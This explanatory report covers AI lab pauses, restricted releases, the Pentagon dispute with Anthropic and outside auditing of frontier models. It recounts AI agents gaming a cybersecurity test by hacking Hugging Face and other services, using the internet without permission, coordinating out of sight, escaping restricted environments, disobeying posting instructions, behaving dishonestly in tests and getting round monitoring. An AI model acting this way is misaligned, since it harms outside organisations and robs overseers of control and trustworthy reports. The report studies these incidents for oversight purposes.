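Google had improved LaMDA's safety since 2021, but Bard still invented facts. The market had changed more than the model's safety had, and Bard's launch is the clearest known case of a rival's release leading a company to stop holding a model back.

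The 22-month wait was expensive. OpenAI took the lead in chatbots, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Hurrying was expensive too. After Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video in February 2023, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion. (Prakash prints $100 million, which is far too low.)

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

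Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Some of these organisations reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). That is a large benefit if people fixed them. But the organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. People who know each system still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, which Anthropic expects to become the bottleneck.

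One analyst at Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the programme, used the model to review eight working systems with 138 code repositories in 12 days. Booz Allen said such a review used to take a larger team several months. An attacker could presumably save as much time, which is the argument for restricting the model.

Anthropic has gradually loosened the restriction but has not ended it. By December, it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.2, to US public-sector security teams that passed its checks. Anthropic decides who qualifies, so a small hospital outside the programme gets no help with its own software, though it benefits when others fix programs it also uses. The cost to Anthropic is unknown, but it can still earn money from approved customers and sell other models to everyone else.

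### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had already paused one model before it learned of the Hugging Face break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. For example, it published results on the public website GitHub after OpenAI had told it to post them only on Slack.

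OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work, and then restored limited access. It gave no dates for the pause, but limited access had been back for several weeks when it published its account on 20 July. OpenAI concluded that the episode confirmed the value of trying out models gradually.

On the same day, OpenAI's investigators linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two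 weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI found that the break-in did nothing to improve their scores.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff removed the access they knew about. But the leaders of that response did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents were back online by 8 July. Security alerts did not lead OpenAI to the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

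OpenAI later estimated that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already monitored much of its training and internal coding work, but not these tests.

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters on any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually restored this work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs continued.

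OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking as a second reason for slowing down. The pause was therefore partly a precaution, though it came after harm had already occurred.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so the public could not check it as it happened. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what had happened in the break-in, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated why the agents had behaved as they did. But OpenAI decided when to resume. According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest run on 28 August.

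OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure for the cost. It still began releasing Astra about six weeks after discovering the break-in.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days.

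The September escape came just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the summer's repairs had left at least one gap. But OpenAI's monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes, whereas in July the agents had been back online for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. This suggests the first pause made OpenAI faster at detecting escapes, even if it did not prevent them.

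The second pause also helped people outside OpenAI. During the exercise, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and Brotli's developers released fixed versions. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

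OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September. The company had planned to release the model in October but held it back because of dishonesty and unauthorised actions in testing. OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model, and just after an embarrassing escape, when it had strong reasons to avoid another failure.

Customers could still use OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so holding back GPT-6.1 only delayed an upgrade. The public account comes largely from what OpenAI's staff told the *Wall Street Journal*, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse GPT-6.1 behaved than Astra, or how close the company came to releasing it.

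### Anthropic's pause in training

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had configured wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

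A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also planned an independent review with METR. Like OpenAI, Anthropic reported on its own pause and did not publish what the pause cost.

Mythos 5 belonged to the line of models that Anthropic was keeping from the general public because of their hacking ability. As with the Hugging Face break-in, restricting release came too late to protect the organisations affected, because the model entered their systems during testing.

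### The Pentagon's penalty for Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a model it already had. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits or directly see how the Pentagon used its model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

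At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop those as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

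Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason, mainly for its limit on weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work together to make the systems more reliable.

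Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he thought it conflicted with democratic values. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. Reliability was a smaller part of this objection, though Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but it could strengthen the case for limiting surveillance by making surveillance more effective.

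On 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. In early March, the Pentagon formalised the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts in California and Washington.

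#### The government's case

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. A strong argument for this position is that elected governments, rather than companies, answer for military decisions, as Amodei himself accepted, and that a commander cannot stop to negotiate terms of use during an operation.

The government also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate at a critical moment and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government supported this by saying that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms of use. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

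The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. They appear to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the wording of those contracts makes the limits as firm as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for.

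#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond before penalising it. By then, the government had conceded that Anthropic could not access its model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the broad penalties were illegal.

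The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law. That law covers interference by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too.

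According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The majority also decided that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic had said in public. The law firm criticises this reading as too broad, asking whether a logistics company would also become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

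Anthropic cited the unpredictability of AI as a reason not to let a model select and attack targets alone, while the government cited it as a reason not to depend on a supplier it didn't trust. Two of the judges seemed to share the government's concern at a hearing in May, where one of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A think tank aligned with Trump later cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

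Both rulings stand, so Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain. Contractors must remove Claude from their Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three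 major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

#### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and the company told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as other customers left. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation and called the potential loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

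Anthropic could absorb a loss on that scale. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026). The whole $200 million agreement was less than 1% of that revenue. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work might have had to give in.

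The government has also kept dealing with Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that officials were discussing working with the company on Mythos, and by December, approved public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2.

### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out the Pentagon dispute because Anthropic was limiting how a customer could use its model, not delaying a release or pausing its own work.

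| Case | Before or after harm or misbehaviour | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release | Before | Nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, and others had copied the model |
| LaMDA release | Before | 22 months | ChatGPT's success |
| Claude Mythos general release | Before | Since April 2026 | Still restricted in December |
| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use | After | Not disclosed | New tests and monitoring |
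| OpenAI's summer training pause | After | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | New safeguards |
| OpenAI's September training pause | After | Up to 11 days | New safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | After misbehaviour in tests, before customers used it | Shelved in September 2026 | No known end |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | After | Several weeks | Not disclosed |

In all four cases where a company held back a release, it acted before the public could use the model freely, but all four pauses in a company's own training or internal use came after a model had done something it should not have. One likely reason is that a release has a date and a formal decision, so somebody has to ask beforehand whether the model is ready. Training and testing continue every day, and OpenAI interrupted them only after a break-in at another company. OpenAI's extra restrictions on Astra in August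 are a partial exception, because OpenAI imposed them in response to what Astra might be able to do.

The training pauses were also much shorter than the delays to releases. A short pause may be enough to fix a known weakness in a test environment, but two weeks is very little time to change how a model behaves. OpenAI's response relied heavily on better isolation and monitoring.

Google's restraint with LaMDA is the only episode that competition clearly ended. Competition may have shortened others without outsiders noticing, because a company that resumes work under commercial pressure can say, perhaps truthfully, that its safeguards are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need any outside body's agreement to resume work after their pauses.

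Courts examined the Pentagon dispute more closely than any outsider examined the other cases. Judge Lin had the negotiators' emails, sworn statements and the government's memorandum. The public has no comparable record of how OpenAI decided to restart training or to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

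## What can outside auditors find out?

An outside auditor can test how a model behaves, check whether a company's controls work and compare the company's public claims with its records. How much the auditor learns depends mainly on what the company lets it see. But even an auditor with complete access could not show that a model will always behave as its developer intends, because researchers still understand only a small part of what happens inside these models.

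### What each kind of access allows

The simplest way to examine a model's behaviour is to send it requests and read the answers, which is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this much, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. Black-box testing also exposes few secrets and works the same way however the model is built. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the staged blackmail scenario, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

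Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. Suppose a model refuses a thousand requests to help attack a power grid. An auditor who can only query the model can't tell whether it is unable to help or has only been trained to refuse. With white-box access, the auditor can retrain the model slightly to remove the refusals and ask again. The auditor can also use the weights to calculate which changes in wording are most likely to defeat the safeguards.

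White-box access lets an auditor use interpretability tools such as the J-lens. But the auditor would have far more to look at than anyone can interpret, and still could not rule out a hidden fault.

An auditor examining a company's controls needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, such as code, documents and internal test results. Logs and conversations with staff also help. If a company says a monitor checks everything its coding agents do, an auditor can have an agent take a harmless but forbidden action and see whether the alarm goes off. The auditor can also count how many agents the monitor covers and ask the people on duty what they did about the last ten alarms.

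Auditors can check controls without explaining how the model works, so they can reach firmer conclusions about controls than about alignment. For example, they could test whether OpenAI's central switch stops a research model within 35 seconds. But they can't establish whether the controls would hold against a model that tried to defeat them in a way nobody had thought to test.

To check a company's public claims, an auditor has to see the unpublished test results, find out which version of the model the company tested, and read the records of its decisions. With these, the auditor can tell whether the company left out bad results or ignored its own safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a model showed no deception in 5,000 tests, but nobody can currently confirm that it would never deceive anyone.

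### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be anything from three weeks of sending questions to years of inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make the difference clear to an audit's readers.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
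| 2. Moderate | Several months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting, and staff not following policy | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the auditors' own monitoring |
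| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, a few pilots had reached level 1, and they thought level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 depend on technology that doesn't fully exist, such as hardware that can prove what computations it has run.

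By one rough estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers can easily afford this. Even $10 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The proposal covers whole companies, including models that only employees use. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when a company changes something the findings depend on. For example, if auditors approved a coding agent because it had no internet access, their approval should end the day the company gives it a browser.

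The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors, not how well anyone understands the model. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty. A completely honest company could still have a model with a fault that neither it nor its auditors can see. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger auditing industry.

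### What outside reviews have found

Outsiders have tested models' behaviour for years. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers checked GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. In 2026, reviewers began to look more closely at how the companies themselves work.

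The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how hard it is for outsiders to audit quickly. OpenAI first gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research two days on site. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, the same sort of technology they were investigating, to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

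Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Each sent one researcher to assess how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could get round it. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

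METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. Agents could in principle have hidden some of their actions or got round limits on what they were allowed to do, and some agent activity was not monitored at all. The published accounts don't say that any agent had used these weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October.

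This leaves open whether any repairs worked, since a repair can fail or create a new gap. A reviewer could check by trying the same attacks again. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the exercise, so the findings describe its monitoring in July, not how well it works now.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and that they would not disclose those removals on their own. There are good reasons to hide details of a security flaw, at least until the company has fixed it, but readers can't judge how serious the flaws were or whether the omitted material would change their view. Even so, two outsiders found new weaknesses in an important control in three weeks, which is good evidence that such reviews are worth doing.

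A METR review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how fast the company was developing AI rather than its safeguards. METR used interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI accounted for much of the increase, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

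The finding was potentially awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR could still publish it, but Anthropic removed material that would have let METR give more detailed estimates. METR's staff also disagreed about some of the conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that the full explanation was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

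### How far have embedded evaluators come?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had come closer to doing this than OpenAI had.

Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September, but hadn't yet settled what the firm could see or how it would report its findings. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access.

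METR's six-person team has Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

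Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and publication rights afterward.

OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
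|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves the staff it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
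| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are good. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

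But this is much less than employee-like access. None of the four organisations can read staff messages on Slack. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

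These restrictions could matter a lot. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in, but one limited to a single training run and a list of approved staff probably wouldn't have.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak has inside knowledge of the company, but he may also have a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him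 and two other safety researchers.

A larger omission is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An outsider could check this without any advance in interpretability. The closest plan is a second Transluce project in early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to explain how its test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader review of monitoring, which would be a good chance to check the October fixes.

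### When the company picks and pays its auditor

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, since the company can hire someone more lenient the next year. Other companies may also avoid an auditor with a reputation for being difficult. Even without a bribe, the prospect of losing work can sway an auditor's judgement enough to make a doubtful case look like a pass.

The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor and, as The National Law Review pointed out, sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence.

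Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture appears not to meet that standard, and publishing a damaging report about Claude could hurt its partnership with Anthropic.

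METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but much of its work still depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. METR and Redwood acknowledged that worries about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

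The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, supports letting companies choose auditors that need no government licence, arguing that this avoids the usual problems of licensing and leaves companies free to adapt. If something went wrong, an audit could also help a court decide whether a company had been careless. But that depends on the audit being honest, and a well-known experiment shows that audits can go badly wrong when the audited company is the auditor's customer.

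#### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

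The researchers worked with the regulator and divided plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other group, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the plant for money.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants without warning and repeated the measurements.
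- Later in the experiment, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed the true figures were often above the limit. Auditors under the new rules reported higher, more accurate figures and were much less likely to pass a plant that was exceeding it.

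The plants then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most. This is the most important result, because honest reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the researchers could attribute the reductions to the new rules rather than to existing differences between the plants.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the law, which gave the plants a reason to respond to an honest report. And a second engineer can remeasure the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures a model's true alignment.

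#### Which remedies would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest remedy to copy. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and an independent body could hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and would require another source of funding at level 3 and above.

Assigning auditors at random would be possible but harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills. If only three could audit a company's training systems, and one had recently worked for that company, only two would be left for the random draw. An independent body could still choose the auditor without letting the company reject one for being too strict.

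A second team could repeat part of each audit. This would work well for controls and public claims, because the team could run the same attack on a monitor or compare a published score with the original results. It would work less well for judgements about alignment, because two teams might use the same flawed test and reach the same wrong answer.

Paying auditors for accuracy would also work best when they are checking controls. The independent body could have the company hide 20 harmless faults in a copy of its monitoring system and pay the auditors partly according to how many they found. For questions about a model's motives, nobody would have a correct answer to compare with the auditors' answers.

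Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards from financial auditing, such as a waiting period before people move between an auditor and an AI company. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw approval from an auditor whose work was poor, so auditors would also face a penalty for being too lenient.

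### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegated checks

A regulator can also come to depend on the company it is supposed to check. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to do some of its safety work. This arrangement failed to stop a dangerous design in Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing everyone on board.

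In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know the full extent of the change. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Most 737 MAX pilots first learned of it after the crash in Indonesia.

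A US House of Representatives committee found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known about safety concerns and had not passed them on. These employees had plenty of expertise, but they worked for a company that wanted to keep to its schedule and avoid expensive pilot training, and the FAA didn't know enough to ask the right questions.

Delegation can work. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became very safe, and manufacturers often know more about a new design than the regulator can. But the regulator needs enough staff and information to challenge what manufacturers tell it. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

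An AI company could repeat Boeing's mistake by making a late change that its auditors don't hear about. A model might pass an audit as a chatbot and then gain access to a computer a week before release. At level 2, auditors would guard against this by verifying that the company deploys the same model they examined. They would also need the company to tell them about changes to the model's tools and safeguards.

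Investigators could trace the Boeing crashes to a faulty reading and a piece of software that engineers understood, and Boeing could then redesign the software. The limits of today's interpretability tools suggest that if an AI agent caused a disaster, investigators might establish what it did without finding out why. They would then have less confidence that a repair had worked.

### Secrecy, security and too few auditors

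AI companies object that evaluators could take their trade secrets to a rival. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with negotiations, who said that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after promising them independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

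Companies can address reasonable worries about secrets without controlling an auditor's conclusions. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. A company can also limit its most sensitive material to one or two members of the audit team. Companies already share secrets under strict terms with financial auditors and with the security specialists they hire to attack their systems.

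Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies the way the American nuclear industry's inspectors compared its plants.

The hardest cases involve information that is both secret and essential to the finding. For example, if McCandlish is right about the causes of Anthropic's acceleration, publishing them would increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publishing a shorter version. Evaluators should at least be free to say that a redaction has weakened the public evidence for their conclusion.

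Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each new person with access is another possible route for a thief. If an evaluator copied a model's weights to a laptop and lost it, the damage could be enormous. But evaluators can do white-box tests without taking the weights away, because the company can run the experiments on its own computers and show them the results. Casper and colleagues recommend a combination of technical, physical and legal protections to keep this access secure. Evaluators can also delay publishing a flaw until the company has fixed it.

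The shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of experience. Six evaluators would have to choose a small part of the company's work to examine, and they might miss something important elsewhere.

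A small team can still do useful work if it discloses what it hasn't examined. It could begin with controls, where a few weeks of testing have already produced results, and sample at random so that the company can't predict where it will look. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That investment could pay to train many more evaluators, though they would depend less on the companies they assess if the money came from a shared fund.

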